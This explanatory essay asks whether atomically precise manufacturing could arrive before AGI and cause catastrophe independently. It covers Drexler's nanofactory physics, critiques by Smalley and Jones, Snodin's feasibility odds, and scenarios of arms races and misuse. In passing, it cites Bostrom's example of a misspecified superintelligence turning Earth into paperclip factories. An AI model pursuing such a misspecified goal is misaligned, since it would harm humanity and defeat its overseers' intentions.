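# Whether atomically precise manufacturing could arrive before AGI as an independent catastrophic risk

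## The technology and the argument that AI should come first

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed way of making useful products by mechanically placing molecules so that each atom ends up in its designed position. Nobody has built a factory that works this way, and scientists disagree about whether anybody could. A working factory might make nearly everything that industry makes today, quickly and from common materials, and its products could include weapons and more factories. Since the early 2000s, some writers have argued that the world would be safer if very advanced artificial intelligence came before APM, because such AI could protect people from what the factories might make.

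The argument makes APM relevant to the dispute over how fast to develop AI, but it is persuasive only if APM could plausibly arrive before advanced AI, without AI's help, and then cause a catastrophe.

### From nanotechnology to the nanofactory

Most of what people call nanotechnology has little to do with such factories. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defines the word in *About Nanotechnology* as understanding and controlling matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Many materials have different properties at that size, such as greater strength, better heat conduction or a different colour. Carbon nanotubes and the scanning tunnelling microscope, which images a surface with a very sharp tip and can move single atoms on it, both count as nanotechnology. Neither provides a way to manufacture a large object from a design file.

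In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed machines that would build molecules by controlling where they react. His model was the ribosome, the molecular machine in living cells that reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids into proteins. Chemists have no comparable control over most molecules. They mix ingredients and let the molecules collide, so if a large molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, they can seldom replace one particular atom without affecting the others. A machine could do this by holding the large molecule and bringing a small reactive one to the right spot.

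Drexler expected engineers to build the first such machines from proteins, then use them to make tougher ones out of ceramic, metal or diamond. The tougher machines, which Drexler called assemblers, could make "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including more assemblers. In the book, Drexler predicted that all this would happen within ten to fifty years, or by 2036 at the latest.

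Drexler called this first vision nanotechnology, but people now usually call it molecular nanotechnology to distinguish it from the nanotubes. Drexler's account of APM centres on a different machine, the nanofactory. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, interviewed Drexler and four other specialists for *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), which describes how a nanofactory would work. The machine would be desktop-sized or larger and would take in simple molecules made of abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Inside, arrays of tiny devices with their own motors and gearboxes would grip these molecules and bring them together in a set order to form chosen bonds, a process called mechanosynthesis. A data file would specify the product, as in 3D printing, and the product could be another nanofactory.

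The assemblers of 1986 were small and mobile, whereas a nanofactory's machinery stays inside the factory. Drexler also told Open Philanthropy that APM does not include a universal assembler, which could make any possible object, and that the evidence for APM's feasibility is stronger than the evidence for molecular nanotechnology. An objection to one therefore may not apply to the other. Older texts call APM "molecular manufacturing", which makes the two easier to confuse. Open Philanthropy knew of arguments that APM or molecular nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe, but of none that other kinds of nanotechnology could.

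Even the term APM is loose. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, define it as the assembly of materials with atomic precision, and add that it does not exist and may not be feasible. Yet ribosomes assemble proteins with atomic precision in every living cell. Whether APM "exists" depends on how much one packs into the word, and Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, unpacks it into three levels. (EA is effective altruism, a movement concerned with finding the most effective ways of doing good.)

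Core APM, the lowest level, is any system of atomically precise machines, each 1 to 100 nanometres across, that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. The ribosome is one such system, so core APM is certainly possible.

Complex APM is close to the machinery Drexler has in mind. Its parts are very stiff, it runs in a vacuum, and it performs many operations per second. Its products go to successively larger assembly machines until the final product is a metre or more across. Snodin relaxes the standard a little here by allowing machines and products that are only mostly atomically precise.

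Consequential APM is complex APM that can make many kinds of complex, very high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, with each kilogram of machinery producing a kilogram of product in three days or less. Drexler projects even better performance.

The ribosome is evidence for the first level only; the other two have no natural example. The fears about APM concern the third level. A machine that placed every atom correctly but took a year to make a gram would be a major scientific achievement, but it would be of no use to an army. Snodin also uses a wider term, advanced nanotechnology, for any nanoscale machinery whose manufacturing power matches or exceeds that of consequential APM, whether or not it relies on stiff parts and mechanical placement. The wider class is better for judging danger, because a weapon made by soft, wet machinery would be as dangerous as the same weapon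 made by the stiff machinery Drexler described.

### Which AI has to come first

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and war, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud treated both assemblers and AGI as dangers because either could automate military production. Arms build-ups could then be so fast that a state slightly behind its rival might lose everything, so each side would feel pressure to start first. Gubrud thought both technologies might arrive in the first few decades of the twenty-first century, though in 1997 no one was "even close" to an assembler.

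Today AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but definitions require different levels of performance. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines an AGI as performing at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a standard that Morris and colleagues place much higher on their scale, near the 99th percentile of skilled adults. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that AGI is a family of related thresholds with different strategic implications.

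Transformative AI, the threshold that Snodin uses, is AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term is defined by effects, so a highly capable system that nobody had yet put to use would not qualify. Superintelligence refers to ability far above AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as an intellect far better than the best humans at almost everything, including original science, sound judgement and dealing with other people. Genewein and colleagues set a higher threshold, requiring a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

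Which technology comes first can depend on which of these thresholds is used. In 2023 the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued, using a threshold at the bottom of the range, that the language models of that year were already AGI. If they were right, AGI arrived before APM. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes two higher thresholds, a "minimal" AGI that can do what most people typically can and a "full" AGI that can also achieve exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so a forecaster who switches from the minimal threshold to the full one gives APM that much longer to arrive first.

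If a laboratory built a nanofactory five years after the first median-level AGI and five years before the first superintelligence, AGI would have come first by the standard of Genewein and colleagues. But anyone relying on a superintelligence to guard against the nanofactory's products would not yet have one.

The dangers of the laboratory's nanofactory would count as risks from AI if AGI had designed it. The independent risk from APM is the chance of a catastrophe from APM that people develop before AGI and without depending on it. Only that risk can be a reason for wanting AI sooner.

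### Bostrom's argument

According to Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, the question of whether nanotechnology or AI would arrive first had come up at meetings of the institute, a non-profit devoted largely to nanotechnology, ever since its first conference. Bostrom's 2003 paper contains a one-paragraph argument, near the end, about which order would be preferable.

If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually. Humanity will therefore have to take what Bostrom calls "the gamble of superintelligence" at some point, whatever else happens. The builders might make the system serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might make a mistake in specifying its goals. Bostrom's example of such a mistake is a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories.

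But a superintelligence that turned out well could help reduce or eliminate other threats to human survival. Bostrom's leading example is the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If superintelligence comes first, humanity may face only the risk from superintelligence, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces that risk as well, provided it survives nanotechnology. Bostrom concludes that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seems to be the way to minimise the overall risk.

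Bostrom gives no numbers, but a little algebra brings out the structure. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology does so if it arrives with no superintelligence to guard against it, and *r* the chance that it does so once a benevolent superintelligence is on guard. The chances of coming through both are then:

- superintelligence first: (1 − *s*) × (1 − *r*)
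- nanotechnology first: (1 − *n*) × (1 − *s*)

Because the factor (1 − *s*) appears in both lines, the first order is safer whenever *r* is smaller than *n*, however dangerous superintelligence is, as long as *s* is below 100%. With invented values of 20% for *s*, 10% for *n* and 1% for *r*, the chance of survival is about 79% in the first order and 72% in the second. The argument can therefore appeal even to people who are frightened of AI. It also assumes that *s* is the same in both lines, so haste must not make superintelligence more dangerous. Bostrom includes the phrase "with great care" to meet that condition.

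Nanofactories would exist even if superintelligence came first. Bostrom lists the technologies a superintelligence would probably develop, including mature molecular manufacturing, whose applications he expects to include weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely. The order determines whether something far more capable than a human government is in charge when nanofactories arrive.

Until about 2010, APM was among the dangers that writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) discussed most. They have discussed it less since, and few have publicly explained why. Bostrom's more general argument has outlasted the interest in nanotechnology. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) likens humanity to a patient with heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation. The disease includes a background level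 of existential risk that seems likely to grow as powerful technologies other than AI emerge. But the introduction names war and new bioweapons as the threats for an aligned superintelligence to deal with, and ordinary ageing and illness weigh most in the paper's calculation.

### What has to be true

The paragraph of 2003 takes a good deal about nanotechnology for granted. For its feasibility Bostrom relies on Drexler's 1986 book. That it might win the race, and that people would then use it to devastating effect, are premises that the paper states without defending. Four conditions have to hold before the danger from APM becomes a reason to hurry AI:

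1. APM is possible, and at Snodin's consequential level. Open Philanthropy found little consensus on this in 2015.
2. People build it before AGI and without AGI's help. Drexler already expected in 1986 that advances in computer-aided design would bring assemblers sooner, so "without" may be harder to satisfy than "before".
3. Somebody then uses it catastrophically. Bostrom has deliberate use in mind, in war or by terrorists; the more famous fear is grey goo, a hypothetical swarm of self-copying machines that consumes the living world.
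4. Earlier AI would have prevented the catastrophe. The AI would have to be on humanity's side and equal to the task, and Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

The independent risk is the product of the probabilities of the first three conditions: that APM is possible, that it arrives first and unaided if it is possible, and that it causes a catastrophe if it does arrive first and unaided. One low probability is enough to keep the risk low. If each were one in two, the risk would be one in eight, but if the second were one in a hundred, the risk would fall to one in four hundred. The fourth condition determines how much of that risk earlier AI could remove.

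## Whether a molecular factory is physically possible

The first of the four conditions is that APM is possible. Nobody has a nanofactory to test, so people have to argue about it from calculations. Most of these come from one technical book, Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of a doctoral thesis at MIT. The book starts with the physics of molecules in motion, and Drexler then designs bearings, gears, motors and computers at molecular size and combines them into a factory that could sit on a desk.

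### From feedstock to product

The factory weighs about a kilogram and takes in small organic molecules dissolved in a liquid. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who want to build such a factory, suggests simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas, propane or acetylene as the main ingredient. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) trace how the material moves through Drexler's design.

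The factory first sorts the molecules in its feedstock. Receptors, which are pockets shaped to fit one kind of molecule, bind their molecules on the feedstock side, carry them inside and release them. Passing the molecules through several receptors in a row removes impurities, and the molecules end up in a known order and orientation. The sorting has to be thorough because the next stages make the molecules highly reactive, and a stray one could bond in the wrong place.

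The next machines, which Drexler calls mills, use belts and rollers to press reactive molecules against half-finished parts. Each mill repeats one operation. The factory makes unusual parts with computer-controlled arms, which are slower but programmable. An arm holds a molecular tool loaded with a few atoms, presses it against the part until the atoms transfer, and swaps the spent tool for a fresh one. In one of Drexler's proposed reactions for adding carbon, the device pushes a very reactive carbon atom into a strained double bond on the part. It then twists a quarter turn to break one of the two bonds between the carbon and the tool, and pulls away to break the other.

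The mills produce blocks between 0.1 and 1 micrometre across (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). Larger arms join the blocks into bigger blocks, still larger arms join those, and so on through ten stages until the product is about 20 centimetres across. Drexler calls this convergent assembly. The bigger machines work more slowly, but each movement adds far more material.

Open Philanthropy reproduces the performance figures from the first page of *Nanosystems*. The machinery would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a small atom. Each device would perform more than a million operations per second, and the factory would build a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). The detailed example that Freitas and Merkle describe would take about an hour.

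A factory could fall somewhat short of these figures and still count as consequential APM. Snodin notes that Drexler expects products to cost a dollar per kilogram or less, while consequential APM allows up to $1,000. A one-kilogram factory would also qualify if it needed three days to make its own weight, about 26 times as long as 10,000 seconds.

### Five million billion devices

A million operations per second sounds like a lot for a mechanical arm, but small machines are naturally quick. If an arm is a million times shorter and its tip moves at the same speed, it completes each stroke in a millionth of the time. The number of arms is harder to picture. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so if each operation adds one atom, the factory needs:

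5 × 10²⁵ atoms ÷ (10⁴ seconds × 10⁶ operations per second) = 5 × 10¹⁵ devices

One such device working alone would take about 1.6 billion years to make a gram.

In theory, a factory with five million billion devices would fit on a desk. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler also sketches a minimal machine for building diamond-like materials. Freitas and Merkle give its size as about 20 million atoms and 100 moving parts, in a cube 100 nanometres on a side. If every device in the factory were that size, together they would weigh about two grams and fill five cubic centimetres. Chris Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* groups fabricators into production modules of several thousand each, so a designer would have to work out one module and then repeat it.

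The output is not outlandish for a kilogram of machinery either. Snodin points out that some bacteria double in about ten minutes and that ribosomes can make their own weight in protein in roughly five to twelve minutes. But ribosomes only join ready-made amino acids, and a cell can tolerate many faulty proteins.

Drexler's factory has to be much more accurate. In a popular account from 1991, Drexler put the achievable error rate at one in a trillion operations. Freitas and Merkle report one in 10¹⁵ for mature systems and say that the minimal machine could work with one in 100 million. A diamond block one micrometre across contains about 180 billion atoms. At an error rate of one in 10¹⁵, about one block in 5,700 would have an atom out of place. At one in a trillion, about one block in six would, and at one in 100 million, every block would contain nearly two thousand errors.

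A one-kilogram diamond product would need about 300 trillion of these blocks, so the factory would have to catch defective ones or use designs that still work with some atoms out of place. Drexler discusses stopping machinery when it detects a fault and using spare capacity to cover for failed parts, but both become harder as errors become more common.

### Smalley's fingers

The best-known critic of molecular factories was Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley argued that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers" (as quoted by the Foresight Institute). He said a machine would have to control all the atoms around a reaction site, but the fingers needed to do this are themselves made of atoms and would not all fit. He called this the fat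 fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem, in which the atoms of a finger would bond to the atom they were carrying and would not release it.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters that the two men exchanged in *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler began by denying that his assemblers would use fingers to pick up loose atoms one at a time. He said he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do.

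Smalley replied that the problem gets worse with molecules, because each has several atoms to control. He added that a machine that worked like an enzyme would need water. Enzymes cannot make steel, copper, aluminium or crystalline silicon, and Smalley asked what chemistry could do an enzyme's job without water.

Drexler answered that the factory would contain no enzymes. The atoms within a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours as it reacts, so nothing else has to hold them. Conveyors and arms would keep molecules apart until they were meant to meet, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, the designer could change the angle, the reactants or the target. As for materials, chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes with ordinary reactions in solution or from vapour, and mechanical positioning would add control over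 where they happen.

Smalley was not persuaded. He argued that pushing two molecules together will produce some reaction, but usually not the one you want. He had seen no convincing argument anywhere in Drexler's writings that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

Nobody Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that the exchange between Drexler and Smalley had settled the matter, but it did narrow the question. Smalley's objection about fingers applies to a machine that Drexler does not propose. Vapour deposition also grows diamond without water or enzymes, so enzymes working in water are not the only possible chemistry.

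A better objection is that the list of reactions a factory could use may be too short, and only experiments can answer it. Researchers have used microscope tips to carry out several kinds of reaction at chosen sites, and in 2026 *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures* reported building carbon chains on silicon this way, one unit after another. The list may not have to be very long, because Drexler's designs rely heavily on diamond-like materials. The factory needs only enough reliable reactions to make those materials and its own tools, though nobody has yet demonstrated such a set.

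### Heat and stiffness

The physicist Richard Jones, then at the University of Sheffield, raised a different set of problems in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. He thought the debate had become sterile because many critics considered the flaws too obvious to discuss, while supporters tended to answer every criticism by pointing to *Nanosystems*.

Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* reproduces a later summary of the challenges from an interview in *H+* magazine. They include running simulations detailed enough to show whether the proposed gears and shafts would hold their shape, and making realistic assumptions about heat. At room temperature every molecule jiggles constantly, and the "hard" parts of a nanomachine would behave more like rubber.

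Even diamond gets floppy when there is little enough of it. If you shrink a rod a million times in every dimension, it becomes a million times easier to stretch, but the energy of the heat shaking it stays the same. By a standard formula, the typical wobble of a part is

wobble = √(*k*T ÷ stiffness)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and stiffness is the force needed to move the part a given distance. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres, a fraction of an atom's width.

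The factory needs extremely low error rates, so the rare large wobbles matter most. Suppose a reaction goes wrong whenever the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off target along one axis. With a stiffness of 1 newton per metre, that happens about one time in eight. At 10 newtons per metre it happens about one time in a million, and at 20 about one time in 270 billion. So if arms designed for 20 newtons per metre turned out to be half as stiff, the factory would misplace atoms hundreds of thousands of times as often.

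Drexler's side acknowledges the jiggling. Foresight Institute calls thermal noise the most serious limit on what machines can do at this scale, and says designers therefore try to make their materials as stiff as possible. The arms in Drexler's designs are thick and stubby for this reason, since doubling the thickness of a solid arm makes it about sixteen times harder to bend. The calculation above may also overstate the problem, because a slightly misaligned molecule may still react correctly. However, a commenter on Snodin's essay argues that even a perfectly steady arm does not help much if the object it is working on sways relative to it.

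The same commenter thinks Drexler's estimates of friction are too low. Some of the best real bearings of this size, made of nested carbon nanotubes, seem to have orders of magnitude more friction than Drexler's figures. Friction produces heat, which adds up across 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. If each operation wasted as much energy as it takes to break one carbon–carbon bond, the factory would give off about 3 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle. If each operation wasted a hundred times as much, the one-kilogram factory would give off nearly 300 kilowatts.

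At the three-day pace that Snodin's definition allows, even the wasteful version of the factory would give off only about 11 kilowatts of heat. Heavy friction is therefore a stronger argument against Drexler's headline speeds than against a factory just fast enough to be dangerous. Snodin welcomed the comment and did not try to rebut it.

Jones's other main doubt, as Open Philanthropy reports it, is about how to get from soft machines to stiff ones. Drexler would start with soft, protein-like machines, which work in liquid, whereas stiff machines need a dry, inert space. Jones finds it completely unclear how to make that transition, but does not think specific technical arguments rule it out.

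The gap is large. Drexler expects an early soft machine to position things to about a nanometre, and by the formula above, reducing wobble tenfold requires a hundredfold increase in stiffness. A stiff factory might be physically possible and still be out of reach because nobody can build the machine needed to make it.

### Any object, or enough objects

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, told Open Philanthropy that the idea of building large objects atom by atom "for any material" is flawed. He thought that molecular manufacturing would work with a limited range of materials at best. Open Philanthropy was not sure that Moriarty disagreed with Drexler on this, since Drexler also discusses only a limited range.

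Drexler is partly to blame for the confusion. A section heading in his *Engines of Creation* uses the term "universal assembler", although the book also says that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. Many critics took the heading literally. A single material that a machine cannot handle would refute the claim that it can make any object out of any material. Smalley's remarks about roaming nanobots that would need living cells inside them also address that earlier vision, and have little bearing on a stationary desktop factory supplied with purified chemicals.

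The objections that do apply to APM are about how well it would work: how many reactions are reliable, how stiff the parts are, how much heat they make and whether there is a way to build the first ones. Another is that APM might work with only a limited range of materials, but this would reduce the danger only if it ruled out the dangerous products. Snodin's definition of consequential APM requires many kinds of complex product but does not specify how many materials they are made of. A factory limited to carbon, silicon and a few other elements might still make computers, motors and strong structural parts.

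The Nanofactory Collaboration, which wants to build a molecular factory, does not think *Nanosystems* answered every technical question. Since 2001 it has kept a list of unsolved problems, which includes the concerns that Moriarty and Jones published, and it describes the list as "almost certainly incomplete".

### What the national academies concluded

Two scientific academies looked at the question in the years after the letters. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or in industry.

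Open Philanthropy found that the Royal Society's report is mostly about other kinds of nanotechnology and discusses Drexler's ideas on only two pages. Those pages cite his correspondence with Smalley, one paper he wrote with Phoenix, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. They also describe a machine that could make any object by selecting atoms from its surroundings, so it is unclear how far the report's verdict applies to APM.

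The American review was more careful. Congress had asked whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review by the US National Academies, concludes that it is feasible for materials and for devices of moderate complexity. But self-assembly has no built-in way to correct errors, so products with more parts are more likely to have defects. The committee therefore took up, on its own initiative, the broader question of whether factories could build complex systems with molecular precision.

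The committee concluded that such a factory would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency to make large objects practically. Drexler had offered technical arguments that all of this was attainable, and Open Philanthropy notes that the committee identified no specific flaw in the calculations. But the committee held that the speeds, error rates, efficiencies and range of reactions that such systems might eventually reach could not be "reliably predicted at this time". Too many of the underlying ideas had never been demonstrated, and a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it.

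The committee compared the work to the Russian engineer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of rocket travel into space, and to modern studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space half a century later, but nobody has built a space elevator. The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to something a laboratory could do.

Finding no flaw is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few people were looking. The commenter on Snodin's essay says that scientists convince themselves more often than one might think that Drexler's scheme will not work, but have little reason to publish a rebuttal because it would not help their research or careers. Snodin accepts the point about incentives but still counts the lack of good rebuttals as some evidence in Drexler's favour.

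People in AI safety often treat *Nanosystems* as a lower bound on what a sufficiently intelligent system could build, according to *Drexler's Nanosystems is now available online*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The committee's verdict does not support that use, because if nobody can say what performance is attainable, Drexler's figures could be too high.

### Snodin's odds

Snodin, who has a relevant PhD and had worked on the subject full-time for about nine months, gave numerical estimates for all this in 2022. They are guesses, and Snodin calls them "very unstable". "Feasible" here means that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could build the technology in principle.

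| Technology | Snodin's chance that it is feasible |
|---|---|
| Complex APM | 50% |
| Consequential APM | 5–25% |
| Advanced nanotechnology | 20–70% |

Snodin gives complex APM even odds of being possible, knowing of no convincing argument against it but saying it would not be very surprising if it proved impossible. Atoms come in a limited number of kinds and sizes, and there may be no way to arrange them into the parts the machinery needs.

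If complex APM is feasible, Snodin gives a 10% to 50% chance that consequential APM is too, which is where the 5% to 25% estimate comes from. The machinery might work but break down too often, cost too much to maintain, or never reach the speeds that are possible in theory for small machines. On Snodin's reading, Jones similarly thinks something like complex APM is feasible but doubts it would have the capabilities that make APM consequential.

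The figure for advanced nanotechnology is higher because it also includes other kinds of equally productive machinery. Snodin guesses that if advanced nanotechnology did exist in 2040, there would be about an 80% chance that it did not look like complex APM. Thermal wobble and the jump from soft machines to stiff ones could therefore make Drexler's design unworkable without ruling out an equally productive factory.

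The wider class is the one that matters for judging danger, and 20% to 70% is too high to dismiss the risk on physics alone. But that range is a guess about what an advanced civilisation could ever build, and the chance that people build something in that class before AGI has to be lower.

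## How molecular factories could cause a catastrophe

The third condition is that somebody uses the factories to cause a catastrophe. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder's *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (2008) describes several ways molecular manufacturing may endanger the whole world. States could mass-produce weapons, and fear of a rival's lead could set off an arms race or a first strike. Small groups could get hold of factories, and somebody could release self-copying grey goo.

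A war that killed a hundred million people would be one of the worst disasters in history, but the survivors could rebuild. An existential catastrophe, such as extinction or a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, would be permanent. Bostrom's case for putting AI first is about threats to human survival, and most of these dangers could more easily cause a recoverable disaster than extinction.

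### How fast factories could multiply

Open Philanthropy reproduces performance figures from *Nanosystems* that include production systems able to double in under 10,000 seconds. Suppose a one-kilogram factory and all its copies kept doubling every 10,000 seconds. After 20 doublings, or 2.3 days, their combined mass would be 2²⁰ kilograms, about 1,000 tonnes.

This arithmetic leaves out the power supply. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) uses Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of product would typically give off about 100 megajoules of heat. A one-kilogram factory that makes its own weight every 10,000 seconds would therefore need about 10 kilowatts. It would need about 0.4 kilowatts if it took three days per doubling, the slowest pace that Snodin's definition of consequential APM allows.

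| Doublings | Mass of factories | Fast pace (10,000 seconds) | Power needed | Slow pace (three days) | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 tonne | 1.2 days | 10 megawatts | 30 days | 0.4 megawatts |
| 20 | 1,000 tonnes | 2.3 days | 10 gigawatts | 60 days | 0.4 gigawatts |
| 30 | 1 million tonnes | 3.5 days | 10 terawatts | 90 days | 0.4 terawatts |

Ten gigawatts is the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. Ten terawatts is roughly all the power humanity was generating when Freitas wrote. Real factories would multiply at the fast pace only until they ran out of electricity. With a single one-gigawatt power station, they would have to stop multiplying at 100 tonnes, late on the second day. After that they could produce a steady 10 kilograms per second, so the owner would reach 1,000 tonnes in about three days instead of 2.3, and a million tonnes in more than three years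 instead of three and a half days.

Cooling would also be a problem, because removing 10 gigawatts of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 240 cubic metres per second, the flow of a medium-sized river. At full speed, 1,000 tonnes of factories would use at least 100 kilograms of purified feedstock every second, which a national chemical industry could supply but a group working in secret probably could not.

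Freitas and Merkle add that self-copying machines would eventually wear out, or their owners would give them other work. For example, factories would stop copying themselves while they made weapons.

These limits are looser for more efficient machinery. Drexler thinks 0.1 megajoules per kilogram may be possible in theory, in which case 1,000 tonnes of factories would need only 10 megawatts. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

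### Weapons made by states

A government with consequential APM could re-arm very quickly and cheaply. At $1,000 per kilogram, the highest price Snodin's definition allows, 1,000 tonnes of equipment would cost a billion dollars, a small part of a major power's annual military budget. Open Philanthropy notes that weapons development might also speed up, because engineers could make and test each new part on the spot.

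Before AGI, people would still have to design and test the weapons, and train and command the forces that use them. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud imagines a build-up that takes as little as a day, but full automation in that scenario relies on something like human-level AI. Without such AI, a state could copy hardware in days but would need months or years to turn it into an army.

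Cheap weapons do not make war inevitable. Umbrello and Baum point out that of about 200 nations, only ten have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended arms race. They also think most states want precise weapons that cause little unintended damage, and would use APM mainly to make more of them.

Treaties could restrain states further. Umbrello and Baum expect existing agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to cover some of what APM could make, and Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* argues that the arms control system should take up the subject. Inspectors would have trouble finding a single desktop factory, but a thousand tonnes of them running at full speed would be much easier to find, because they would need large power lines and their waste heat would warm the river used to cool them.

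Such a war could be larger and deadlier than past wars. It would be an existential catastrophe only if it killed nearly everyone or left the winner in permanent control of the rest of humanity.

### The fear of coming second

Gubrud thinks the greater danger is the pressure on each side to start first. Each doubling a country misses leaves it with half as much as its rival, and a lead of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack.

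If manufacturing capacity doubled every 10,000 seconds, a country that started one day late would have about 1/400 as much as its rival. If it doubled every three days, the late country would have about four-fifths as much, and diplomats would have weeks to respond. The danger of a race therefore depends heavily on how fast the factories could double their capacity.

A limited power supply would also shrink the lead. Suppose each country can spare one gigawatt and one starts a day before the other. On the second day, the leader has about 400 times as much machinery. By the tenth day, the machinery in both countries has long stopped doubling, and the leader has only about 14% more. The dangerous period is the first few days, when the ratio is huge, but the leader then has only about a hundred tonnes of machinery. A country with a large conventional army or nuclear weapons might not be very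 vulnerable to that amount.

Gubrud doubts that any country will gain a decisive lead, because research on the underlying technologies is spread around the world and getting even a few years ahead would be very expensive. He also expects nuclear weapons to remain a strong deterrent until nanotechnology is very refined, and doubts that politicians would risk attacking a large nuclear arsenal even then. But governments may still fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead, and Gubrud thinks this fear is the most compelling reason to expect a race.

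Phoenix, who co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, is more worried about the lead itself. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), he says that defences made with APM might not stop attacks made with APM. A country with APM might then attack and destroy the technical base of another that was about to get it, or force that country to accept intrusive surveillance.

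A race could start without a working factory. Gubrud expects this to happen once a factory seems about five years of concentrated effort away. A government that believed its rival was close to building one could strike with the missiles it already had. That belief could be mistaken, so this danger could exist even if consequential APM were impossible.

Phoenix once preferred a government programme to open development. He now thinks it would be safer for hobbyists and academics to develop APM gradually in public, because no country would be likely to get far ahead and society would have time to adjust. Adam Marblestone, one of its scientific advisers, told Open Philanthropy (2014) that he expected the relevant technologies to develop openly, with a few years between meaningful advances.

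A race that ended in nuclear war would be far more destructive than any previous war. A race could also have a permanent result without killing many people, if the winner used its lead to rule the world. Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, list worldwide oppressive government among the dangers of molecular manufacturing. Umbrello and Baum report that Bostrom has suggested APM could help hostile actors set up a world government, while the economist Bryan Caplan thinks this unlikely as long as enough others have APM too.

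### Factories in private hands

A small group could hardly develop APM by itself. It would have to buy, steal or copy a factory that someone else had developed, so this danger arises only if consequential APM is also compact, easy to run and fairly widespread.

The power supply limits a small group much more than it limits a state. With 10 kilowatts, about what a few electric kettles use, the group could run a single one-kilogram factory at full speed and make less than nine kilograms a day, far too little to equip an army. But 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, worries that widespread access could let individuals make things as destructive as nuclear weapons or catastrophic pandemics, and such things could be dangerous even in small amounts.

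Phoenix thinks attacking with factory-made weapons would be much easier than defending against them. Umbrello and Baum are more hopeful. They expect APM to improve sensors and surveillance, which would make small arsenals easier to detect, and they note that few people want to destroy the world. Phoenix is also somewhat reassured that nobody has pursued many of the dangerous uses of biotechnology.

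Drexler suggested to Open Philanthropy that manufacturers could design nanofactories to make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. An owner could try to remove this restriction, so it would be better if the factory could not work without outside help. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, recommends combining two ways to make factories dependent on such help. In a "broadcast architecture", the machines carry no blueprints and wait for instructions from an outside computer. In a "vitamin architecture", they need a part or ingredient that they cannot make themselves. Freitas and Merkle describe a system of tiny robotic arms that build more arms, doubling in number each round. The arms can do this only while someone supplies ready-made parts, electrical power and control signals, so a thief who took only the arms could not make more.

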